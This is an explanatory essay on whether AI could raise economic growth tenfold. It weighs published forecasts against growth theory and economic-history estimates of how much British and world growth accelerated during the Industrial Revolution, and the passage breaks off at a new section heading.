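# Could AI raise economic growth tenfold? Evidence from the Industrial Revolution and the Solow growth model

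## The claim of tenfold growth and the terms needed to judge it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the United States, which economists usually treat as the technological frontier, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. World output has recently grown faster, at roughly 3% a year, because populations have also grown and poorer countries have been catching up. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human work could multiply these rates by about ten, and they cite the Industrial Revolution as a rough precedent.

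Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and put the odds of such an acceleration by 2100 at about even. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had judged it "plausible but far from certain". Both works use the term explosive growth for world output growing by about 30% a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu specify that output in some year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes growth that only restores lost output. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output rose to 95 the next year, growth that year would be 36%, but it would not count as explosive because output would still be below its earlier peak.

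People who build AI tend to forecast very fast economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of these forecasts in order to argue against them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" gives 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. In conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave a range of 10–20% and ruled out 300%. Forecasts from within Anthropic therefore differ by a factor of five or more.

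Most published estimates by economists are far smaller. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, the lowest being Daron Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are 18 and 30. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. The forecast of 18 comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who simulate an economy in which machines can do every task within twenty years.

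In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is one in five.

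### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation when comparing years. GDP per head is GDP divided by population. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP, and it is the measure used to define explosive growth. The bet uses GDP per head in one rich country, with a growth threshold of 15%, so the fast-growth side could win without explosive growth occurring.

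Korinek said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that GDP is also a broad measure of a nation's welfare, with some important distinctions. These matter for AI because a free program that gives good medical advice might greatly improve people's lives while adding almost nothing to GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu base their definition on what competent statistical agencies would measure, so such benefits do not count towards the 30%.

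Output can rise because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because somebody finds a better way of using the same people and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Its growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of the inputs, and economists also call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. Acemoglu forecasts TFP, while Korinek and Suh forecast output, which also rises when people build more machinery. The two numbers in Cunningham's table are therefore not quite comparable, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap between 0.07 and 18.

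*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) coined the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes research in those industries more productive as it improves. Its older examples are steam power and the electric motor, and its newer one is computers. A better bread oven does not qualify, since it helps only bakers. AI very likely qualifies, but that does not imply a tenfold acceleration. Electricity and computers both spread through the American economy while GDP per head went on growing at about 2% a year.

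"Transformative AI" is harder to define. Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what would count as comparable. Later writers defined the term more precisely, but in different ways. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used it for AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, which makes it true by definition that transformative AI would raise growth tenfold. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, mean AI that lets machines replace labour closely enough to drive growth on their own. The broad sense, AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial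 Revolution did, at least leaves the growth rate an open question.

The Industrial Revolution took place in Britain between about 1760 and 1860. The spinning jenny, a frame on which one person could spin many threads at once, appeared in the 1760s and made yarn cheap. Cloth became cheaper, people bought more of it, and weavers, who still worked by hand, earned more. Then the power loom mechanised weaving too, and hand-loom weavers' wages collapsed. Production moved into factories, and steam engines drove more and more of the machinery. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) stresses how slowly the gains came. Industries that used steam were at first such a small part of the economy that steam affected productivity only after 1830, and real wages stagnated until the middle of the century even as output per worker rose. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts,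 2021) concluded that the period was essentially about a new method of invention, not rapid productivity growth in the short run. If this is right, an observer with good statistics in 1800 could easily have missed that anything unusual was happening.

### The arithmetic of growth

An economy that grows at a rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g) every year, and by (1 + g)^n over n years. The time it takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Small differences in the rate become very large differences in output:

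| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 | 237 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the economy could plausibly be in 15 years, then converting the answer into an annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6% a year, and keeping up that rate for another 15 years would make the economy a hundred times as rich as today. An economy that doubled every year would be more than a thousand times as rich after ten years.

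These are averages, and growth would not jump to its new rate immediately. Suppose output is to rise tenfold in the 15 years to 2041, but growth stays at 2% a year for the first five. Output would then be only 1.1 times its starting level, and growth would have to average almost 25% a year over the remaining ten.

How much of a precedent history offers also depends on whether a rise in growth is measured as a ratio or a difference. In the series of world output that Davidson cites, growth first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, a tenfold rise of 2.7 percentage points over five centuries. A move from 3% to 30% would also be tenfold, but it would be a rise of 27 points. Which comparison is more appropriate depends on what causes growth to speed up.

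### Three things "tenfold" can mean

Someone who predicts a tenfold effect may mean that AI will make the economy ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, after which growth will return to its old rate. Economists call this a level effect. At 2% growth a year, output takes about 116 years to rise tenfold, so a level effect of that size would bring forward more than a century of ordinary growth.

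The prediction may instead be that growth runs at ten times its old rate for a number of years and then subsides. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14. Besiroglu noted that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. Those countries could import existing machines and methods from elsewhere, which countries at the frontier cannot do, so these cases prove little more than that an economy can physically expand that fast.

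The boldest claim is that AI would have a growth effect, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate. Growth of 30% a year for a century would multiply output by about 250 billion. Hardly anyone arguing for explosive growth needs to defend this claim, since a single year above the threshold satisfies Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. Their conclusion therefore doesn't imply permanently faster growth, and showing that 30% growth cannot last would not refute it.

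Level and growth effects are hard to tell apart while they are happening, because a level effect takes time to arrive and growth is faster while it does. Cunningham quotes a worked example by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Suppose AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and such work accounts for 60% of the economy. Output then ends up 18% higher (0.3 × 0.6). Spread over ten years, this adds about 1.7 percentage points to growth each year, and then it stops. The three economists also allow for a growth effect of one point a year, which continues after the ten years, because they expect more productive researchers to invent things faster. For the first ten years the growth figures would combine the two effects, and a statistician could not tell from them alone how much of the growth would last.

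### The production function and diminishing returns

Economists who study growth usually start from a production function: a rule that gives the amount an economy can produce from the amounts of its inputs and the state of its technology. Output depends on how many machines and buildings there are, how many people work, and how well the economy uses both. A common way to write this is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

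where Y is output, K is capital (the machines and buildings), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If firms compete and pay each input what it adds to output, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. A 1% rise in capital then raises output by about a third of 1%, and a 1% rise in labour by about two-thirds of 1%. Doubling both doubles output.

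The formula can also be used to calculate TFP growth. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the output growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in A.

An economy with 100 workers and 100 machines, where A is 1 and α is one third, produces 100 units of output. A second hundred machines raises output to 126, a third to 144 and a fourth to 159, so equal additions of machinery add 26 units, then 18, then about 15. Output reaches 200 only when there are 800 machines. To raise output tenfold through machines alone, the economy would need 100,000 of them.

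These are diminishing returns. The later machines are as good as the first ones, but the same 100 people have to run them all. As Davidson describes it, the workers eventually have their hands full, and another machine adds very little. If every new hundred machines came with a hundred new workers, each addition would yield a full 100 units. Returns diminish because labour is a fixed factor, an input whose quantity does not grow when output grows. Capital is an accumulable input, because an economy can use part of this year's output to build more of it. Populations do grow, but for more than a century rising incomes in rich countries have not led people to have more children, so an economy cannot turn output into more labour the way it turns output into more machines.

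The argument for tenfold growth starts with labour, which Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes as probably the only key input that economies cannot readily scale up as they grow. If computers and robots could do what workers do, a firm could buy labour as it buys machinery. The firm in the example could then add the labour of a hundred workers with every hundred new machines. Diminishing returns would disappear, unless some other input stayed fixed.

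Land is the most obvious input that could limit growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If land entered the formula with an exponent of 0.05, doubling everything else would still raise output by 93%, and the returns to further doublings would diminish only slightly. This assumes the exponent stays constant. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income rises as they become plentiful, and land eventually limits output however many machines there are. A few kinds of work that only people can do, or that customers want only people to do, could limit output in the same way.

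### What the evidence can settle

Historical output data can show how far growth rose around the Industrial Revolution and how many decades it took, but not whether AI resembles whatever caused the rise. Growth accounting splits past growth into the parts due to labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). It shows how much steam, electricity and computers each contributed to growth, and how long each took to do so. Those figures are a fair guide to AI's effect if AI is another general-purpose technology, but a poor guide if it replaces labour altogether, because no economy has yet had machines that do that.

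Growth theory can address that case. A model can show whether tenfold growth follows from a given set of assumptions and which of them the result depends on, but not whether they are true. Simulations fitted to data add measured quantities to such models and can show how quickly automation would have to spread, or how much a few slow tasks would hold back growth. Forecasts compared with current statistics have the advantage of being about AI itself, and they can be proved wrong quite soon. A single year of 15% growth in the United States before the end of 2033 would prove Moll wrong, although it would not show whether the faster growth would last.

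## How much growth rose in the Industrial Revolution

British GDP per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, a roughly fifteenfold rise in the growth rate. People who cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent usually have a comparison like this in mind, but Clancy (2026), who gives these figures in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that they mislead. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* uses rounder numbers, with growth per person rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, 1% around 1870 and 2% today. Two past tenfold rises might make a third seem less outlandish, but the ratio depends heavily on what one measures and from when, and the early rates come from much thinner evidence than their decimal places suggest.

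### How historians estimate medieval output

Nobody measured GDP in the Middle Ages, so Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors reconstructed it by estimating what farms, industries and services produced each year. Their estimates cover England from 1270 to 1700 and Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. Broadberry (2022) describes the method in *British Economic Growth and Development*. For farming before 1492, the team used manor officials' accounts of land, crops and animals. From 1553 they used inventories of farmers' estates, and from 1720 the farmers' own account books. They multiplied acreage by yield per acre to estimate the size of each crop. For industry, they used records of wool exports, duties paid on tin, and a list of blast furnaces with their capacities. They estimated construction partly from cathedral building, and printing from the number of book titles in the British Library's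 lists.

Those estimates come from records, but other parts of the series are closer to assumption. No comparable farm records survive for 1492 to 1553, so the team predicted farm output in those years from prices and wages. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as population, which rules out growth per head in those services. They estimated population before 1541 from the number of tenants on a sample of manors. There is also a figure for 1086, from William the Conqueror's Domesday survey, but comparing it with 1270 requires assuming that prices did not change for the first eighty years.

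In the resulting series, GDP per head grew by 0.18% a year between the 1270s and 1700, 0.19% in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.44% in the second half and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. It had grown slightly faster than that in earlier periods. It grew by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, because the survivors had more land and equipment each. It grew by 0.82% a year between the 1650s and 1700, when population was again falling slightly. In the early nineteenth century, however, GDP per head rose while population was growing by 1.34% a year, which had not happened before. Total GDP therefore grew by 2.08% a year, compared with 0.22% between the 1270s and 1700.

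Gregory Clark built a rival series by adding up wages, rents and the returns on capital. In it, English incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than four centuries earlier. Broadberry objects that Clark assumes a constant number of working days. He argues that people came to work many more days a year, so their annual incomes rose even though daily wages did not. Later research comparing daily wages with the pay in annual contracts supports Broadberry. The two also disagree about timing. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark says the growth of economic efficiency rose from near zero to near 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800. Broadberry sees a much longer build-up, and Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson also estimate that productivity growth began earlier, around 1600.

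### The Crafts–Harley revisions

Economic historians once thought growth during the Industrial Revolution was much faster than they do now. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. From the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued for far lower figures, and the Broadberry series largely confirms them. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts uses that series to estimate that output per worker grew by 0.31% a year over the same three decades, about a quarter of the old estimate. By 1820, half a century after the first patents on Arkwright's water frame and Watt's steam engine, output per worker was only 16% above its 1770 level.

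The industries with the famous inventions were small. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and there was little technical progress in farming or in most services outside transport. Suppose one industry makes up 10% of output and grows by 5% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. Total output then grows by 0.95% a year. A historian who mistakenly gave that industry a weight of 20% would get 1.4%. Estimates of growth in this period are therefore sensitive to how much weight they give to the few industries that changed quickly.

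Growth in total output rose gradually. Crafts estimates that output grew by 1.2% a year from 1770 to 1800, 1.6% from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3% from 1830 to 1860. Much of this growth came from a larger workforce.

### World output since 1700

Most writers on world growth rely on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison and his successors at the Maddison Project. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses Maddison's own estimates for the years before 1820, the project's figures for 1820 to 1989, and World Bank data after that. Maddison estimated that world output grew about 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820, 0.9% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. Growth peaked at 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. Output per head grew 0.07%, 0.5%, 1.3% and 2.9% a year over the same four periods.

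The earliest world figures involve a good deal of judgement. Maddison treated $400 a year, in 1990 prices, as the lowest plausible income per head, because bare subsistence cost about $365 and every society had some richer people. This is a sensible check, but it can also make stagnation an assumption rather than a finding. If a historian has no records for a country and places it near $400 in both 1500 and 1700, its estimated growth between those dates will be about zero. This problem is worse for estimates of world output before 1700.

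The Maddison Project's British figures for 1252 to 1870 come from Broadberry's team, according to *Industrial Revolution began in 1689 or 1649?* (Graves, 2026), so they are not an independent check on Broadberry's estimates. In Graves's tables, the Netherlands has the highest GDP per head in every year from 1510 to 1807. Some of Britain's early growth may therefore have been catching up with a richer neighbour, which is easier than growing at the frontier.

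### Ratios and baselines

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trend lines to the Broadberry series, extended to 1913. They chose by eye the dates at which the trend changes, starting from Broadberry's account, and then checked that nearby dates did not fit better. Trend growth in GDP per head was 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% afterwards.

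Their estimates and the others give very different answers to the question of how much growth rose:

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Ratio | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British GDP per head (Clancy) | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 15 | 0.95 |
| British GDP per head (Broadberry) | 0.18% (1270s–1700) | 0.48% (1700–1870) | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| British GDP per head (Broadberry) | 0.82% (1650s–1700) | 0.74% (1800s–1850s) | 0.9 | −0.08 |
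| British GDP per head, trend (Crafts and Mills) | 0.03% (before 1663) | 1.03% (after 1822) | 34 | 1.00 |
| British GDP per head, trend (Crafts and Mills) | 0.27% (1707–1822) | 1.03% (after 1822) | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| British total output (Broadberry) | 0.22% (1270s–1700) | 2.08% (1800s–1850s) | 9.5 | 1.86 |
| British total output, trend (Crafts and Mills) | 0.60% (1477–1781) | 2.04% (1782–1913) | 3.4 | 1.44 |
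| World GDP per head (Maddison) | 0.07% (1700–1820) | 1.3% (1870–1913) | 19 | 1.2 |
| World total output (Maddison) | 0.5% (1700–1820) | 2.1% (1870–1913) | 4 | 1.6 |

The ratios run from 0.9 to 34. The rises in percentage points are much closer together, and all of them are below two.

Two of the baselines for growth in British GDP per head, 0.18% and 0.03%, come from the same data and cover nearly the same centuries. They differ sixfold because they treat two episodes of growth differently, and either treatment is defensible. Crafts and Mills get 0.03% by treating the Black Death as a single 36% jump in GDP per head that did not change the trend, and by counting the rapid growth after 1663 separately. Together, these episodes nearly doubled income per head, which is most of the growth between the 1270s and 1700. Broadberry's 0.18% is an average that spreads them over more than four centuries.

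The ratio of later to earlier growth is unstable because the earlier rate is close to zero. If later growth is 1% a year, a baseline of 0.05% makes the rise twentyfold, 0.1% makes it tenfold and 0.2% makes it fivefold. These baselines are hard to tell apart, even over four centuries. At 0.05% a year, income in 1652 would have been 22% higher than in 1252, and at 0.1% it would have been 49% higher. An error of about a fifth in the estimate for 1252 could therefore turn a twentyfold rise into a tenfold one, and an error that large is plausible for such a poorly documented year. Crafts and Mills give a 95% confidence interval of 0.00% to 0.06% for annual growth before 1663. With later growth of 1%, the rise would be about 17-fold at the upper end of that interval and infinite at the lower end.

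"Growth rose tenfold" describes only some of the rows well. It is safer to say that growth in British income per head went from very little to about 1% a year.

### How long the change took

On Clancy's dates, the acceleration began after 1652 and was complete by 1850. The growth rate rose fifteenfold over those two centuries, doubling about every fifty years on average. If today's 2% growth rate doubled at that pace, it would reach 30% in the early 2200s. The rise was also uneven. Trend growth per head fell from 0.84% to 0.27% in 1707 and stayed there for more than a century. Even in Clark's chronology, the fastest discussed here, the acceleration took about fifty years, compared with the seven years set in the bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's.

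Growth rose slowly in the Industrial Revolution, but this does not rule out a faster rise from another cause. Anyone forecasting a tenfold rise in the growth rate within a decade or two still needs an argument for the speed of the rise as well as its size, and the Industrial Revolution does not provide one for the speed.

### Clancy's volatility test

Clancy thinks that doubting growth of 20% or more a year today is different from doubting modern growth in the 1700s. Many people find 20% growth unbelievable because it is so far outside experience, and the standard retort is that somebody in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as unbelievable and would have been wrong. But single years in which the economy grew at ten times its long-run average were fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution, and they are much rarer today.

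Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%. The equation that Crafts and Mills fitted implies that yearly growth in GDP per head had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of around 6 percentage points. If yearly growth followed a bell curve, it would have exceeded 0.7% in about 46% of years. Growth of 20%, ten times today's 2%, would be much rarer. With a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly right for the United States including the Depression and the world wars, a bell curve would produce growth that high about once in 6,000 years.

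The first of Clancy's findings therefore follows almost entirely from the old average being close to zero. It still isn't trivial, because an English farmer in 1700 had lived through many years with growth above 1%, while no living American has seen the economy grow by 30% in a year.

Clancy then measures the whole acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth instead of as a ratio, and finds that an equal acceleration today would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year. With the round numbers above, British growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.07% to 1.02%, which is 0.16 of a standard deviation of 6 points. The same fraction of a modern standard deviation of 5 points is 0.8 points, which would raise growth from 2% to 2.8%.

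The result depends on both standard deviations. It falls to 2.3% if we use only the calmer decades since 1950, when the American standard deviation was nearer 2 points. If half the measured volatility of the medieval economy is error in the data, the true standard deviation then was 3 points and the result rises to 3.6%, which is still far below 20%.

### Does volatility measure surprise?

Yearly swings are a poor yardstick because they can make growth very volatile without changing where the economy is heading. Agriculture made up 45.5% of English output in 1381, so a 20% fall in farm output would have cut GDP by about 9%, and a normal harvest the next year would have reversed the loss. Someone used to such swings would have had no reason to expect a century of rising incomes. Crafts and Mills found that shocks faded in this way in every period they examined, and that the variance of yearly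 growth (the square of its standard deviation) was between 35 and 250 times the variance of trend growth.

Growth averaged over long periods better shows how surprising the Industrial Revolution was, because good and bad harvests mostly cancel out. The Crafts and Mills equation implies that GDP per head typically differed from its trend by about 7%. Deviations of that size at the start and end of a fifty-year period would change average growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. The lasting rise of 0.95 points was nearly five times as large, though it was small compared with yearly swings in growth.

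This weakens Clancy's reasoning more than it weakens the conclusion, because modern growth is also less noisy over fifty years than over one. If output now strays about 5% from its trend, the equivalent rise is 0.7 percentage points, which would take growth to 2.7%. Assuming that modern shocks never fade gives the highest estimate, growth of about 5.4%.

More fundamentally, none of these calculations estimates how likely a new trend is. They describe the noise around a trend while the causes of growth stay the same. An observer in 1660 with Broadberry's data would have found trend growth of 0.03% a year both before and after the Black Death, and would have had no statistical reason to expect the 0.84% that was about to begin. The figure of 2.8% is therefore neither a forecast nor a limit on what AI could do. But the three changes in trend that Crafts and Mills found after the Black Death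 were modest: a rise of 0.81 percentage points, a fall of 0.57 and a rise of 0.76. A move from 2% to 30% would be about 35 times as large as the biggest of them.

Part of Britain's acceleration also came from shrinking less often, a source of growth that rich countries have mostly used up. Broadberry argues that this mattered more in the Industrial Revolution than growing faster in good years. An economy that grows by 4% in half of all years and shrinks by 4% in the rest has zero average growth. If it shrinks by only 2% in the bad years, average growth rises to 1%, even though the good years are no better. By contrast, an economy that averages 2% growth a year and shrinks by 2% in one year out of six would average only 2.3% if every fall were replaced with zero growth.

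## Why English growth rose: productivity and the shrinking role of land

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity grew by about 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Productivity growth therefore rose about two and a half times, rather than tenfold. Output growth rose by more, and the paper attributes much of the extra rise to the shrinking role of land. As coal and steam power spread, production depended less on land, which England could not increase, so population growth did less to hold down incomes. If AI made production depend less on labour, growth might speed up for a similar reason.

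### Inferring productivity from wages and population

Estimates of medieval output rest on many assumptions, so the team works instead from real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. The simplest version of their model has two inputs:

Y = A·Z^α·L^(1−α)

Here Z is land, while L and A are labour and TFP as before. The exponent α now belongs to land instead of capital. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and this falls as more people work the same land. Written in natural logarithms, the wage is

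w = φ − α·l + a

where w is the log of the real wage, l the log of labour, a the log of productivity, and φ a constant that includes the fixed amount of land. Economists call this a labour demand curve. On a graph with population along the bottom and wages up the side, it slopes downwards, and α is its steepness. Births and deaths move the economy along the curve, while better technology shifts the whole curve upwards.

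The team uses the Black Death to help estimate the slope, which it needs to measure the shifts. The plague and related deaths cut England's population by about a third, for reasons unrelated to technology. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in population, so α is 0.70. The team skips the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at pre-plague levels.

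Changes in productivity can then be inferred from wages and population. If population rises by 10% and real wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 7%, because otherwise wages would have fallen. Bouscasse and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrialisation in which real wages barely rose. They argue that productivity was rising but rapid population growth kept wages down. A common alternative view, revived by debates about AI, is that the owners of capital took the gains.

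Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose sharply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. The team therefore estimates that productivity growth was zero before 1600. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which cannot happen if the curve relating wages to population slopes downwards and stays fixed. The starting date is less certain than the pattern. The simplest version of the model gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

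"Productivity" in this method covers a lot besides technology, including better institutions and gains from trade and colonies. It would also include any weakening of employers' power to hold wages down, though a slow weakening would bias the results only slightly.

### Why the estimate fell from 19% to 5%

The figure of 5% a decade comes from the team's preferred model. Simpler versions give much faster productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution:

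| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Productivity growth per decade, from 1810 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% | 4.8 |
| Capital added, exponents constant | 3% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Capital added, exponents change after 1760 (preferred) | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Preferred version, with changes in days worked | 3% | 6% | 2 |

Adding capital lowers the estimates because some of the rise in wages came from workers having more equipment. Allowing land to become less important has a much larger effect, but only after 1760.

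Even the preferred figures are rough, with 95% ranges of 1–4% for the earlier period and 3–8% for the later one. The rate may have barely risen, or it may have risen several-fold. Steinsson, summarising an earlier draft, gave 3% a decade after 1600 and 4% between 1760 and 1860, and called the acceleration minimal. No version of the estimates gives a tenfold rise over the 1600–1800 rate.

### What land rents show

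If land's exponent were constant, landowners would receive a constant share of income, and rents would rise in proportion to output. If output quadruples while the rent on an acre only doubles, land's share of income halves. After 1760 England's population and capital stock grew very fast, but land rents rose only modestly. From these data the team estimates that land's exponent fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, while capital's rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36.

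The main reason was the shift to coal for energy. In 1560, people, draught animals and firewood supplied 88% of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850 they supplied only about twice as much energy as in 1560, while total energy use had risen 28-fold and coal provided 92% of it.

England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had stayed as important to production as before, this population growth would have pushed wages down sharply. Wages rose instead, so a model with constant exponents fits the data only if productivity grew 16% a decade. If land became steadily less important, population growth reduced wages less, and productivity growth of 5% a decade is enough to fit the data. Labour's larger exponent also meant that workers received a larger share of output, which raised wages without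 any rise in productivity.

A simpler example shows the effect of land by itself. Dividing the two-input formula by L gives output per head:

Y/L = A·(Z/L)^α

If population grows by 1% a year and land is fixed, land per head shrinks by 1% a year. With a land exponent of 0.5, this takes 0.5 percentage points a year off the growth of output per head. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes off only 0.1 points. If productivity grows by 0.5% a year in both cases, lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.1 raises growth in output per head from zero to 0.4% a year, although technology improves no faster. After a century, people are about 50% richer than they would have been with the higher exponent.

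The same calculation can use the team's estimates once capital is added. If investors keep capital in proportion to output, output per head grows at a rate of (g − α·n)/(1 − β), where g is productivity growth, n is population growth, α is land's exponent and β is capital's exponent. Suppose population grows by 1% a year, close to the average for 1740–1860. With the old exponents and productivity growth of 0.2% a year, output per head would shrink by 0.44% a year. With the 1860 exponents and productivity growth of 0.5% a year, it would grow by 0.32% a year. The new exponents account for 40–50% of the difference between those two rates, depending on whether one changes the exponents or productivity growth first.

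On these numbers, England needed both faster productivity growth and a smaller role for land to raise incomes while its population grew so fast. With the 1860 exponents but productivity growth still at 0.2%, output per head would have kept shrinking slightly.

The split between productivity and land also depends partly on definitions. The steam engine is a technology, and a model with constant exponents would count its effect on the need for land as productivity growth, as Bouscasse and colleagues note. Their low figure of 5% therefore suggests that much of the benefit of new technology came from reducing the need for scarce land rather than from making every input more productive. It doesn't show that new technology mattered little.

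### How important was land to begin with?

The fall in land's exponent can explain a lot of the rise in growth only because the team's starting value is so high. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.54 means that landowners received more than half of all income before the Industrial Revolution and workers less than a quarter. Other models use much lower values. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) sets land's share at 0.3 in the pre-industrial economy, and *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk, 2020) uses 0.25. The team's estimate for 1860, after a century of decline, is close to these pre-industrial values.

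Part of the gap may come from the form of the equation. If land and labour are poor substitutes, wages respond strongly to population even when land's share of income is moderate. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.66, the slope of 0.70 implies a land share of 0.46. That is still well above Hansen and Prescott's 0.3, though they had no good data on pre-industrial income shares either. If the true starting share was closer to 0.3, its decline would explain less of the acceleration in growth, and productivity would have to explain more.

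The team also assumes that land's importance stayed constant until 1760, because the data on capital start then. But coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, when steam engines were very rare. Some of the productivity growth estimated for 1600–1760 may therefore have been an early stage of the same shift away from land. In that case, productivity itself grew by less than 2% a decade in those years, and its growth rate later rose by a factor of more than two and a half.

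### Clark's rival series

Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen found that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% over the same period.

Clark measures productivity growth from incomes, as he does in his output series. He takes a weighted average of the growth in wages, rents and the returns on capital, weighting each by its input's share of income. If all three rise by 10% after inflation, the same inputs must be producing 10% more.

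The method is not what separates the two series. When Bouscasse and colleagues put their own wages, rents, returns and exponents into Clark's formula, they get almost the same productivity series as before. They trace the disagreement to several other things:

- Clark's best-known series, from 2010, contains an error that makes productivity drop by about 22% between 1540 and 1550. He corrected it in 2016.
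- He weights each change by the income shares at the start of the period, while the team averages the shares at the start and the end. This matters mostly before 1600.
- The two sides use different land rents and income shares. Clark's rents for 1250–1500 fall by 32% in his 2010 data and rise by 45% in his 2016 data. To work out labour's share, he again assumes a constant number of working days, 300 a year, and also that 34% of the population always had work.

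The changes to the rent data are large enough to make the early part of Clark's series hard to rely on. Clark wrote that its fluctuations, if real, would be "quite inexplicable". Allen's farming estimates also fit the newer series better.

*Microbes and Markets* (Clark 2016) found that the English economy became more efficient after the Black Death, which points to a weakness in the newer method. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate their slope by assuming that wages rose between the 1340s and the 1360s only because the population fell. If efficiency also rose, the true slope is flatter and land mattered less than they think. They partly answer this objection by showing that estimating the slope from all six centuries of data, instead of from the plague alone, gives very similar results for productivity.

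### From land to labour

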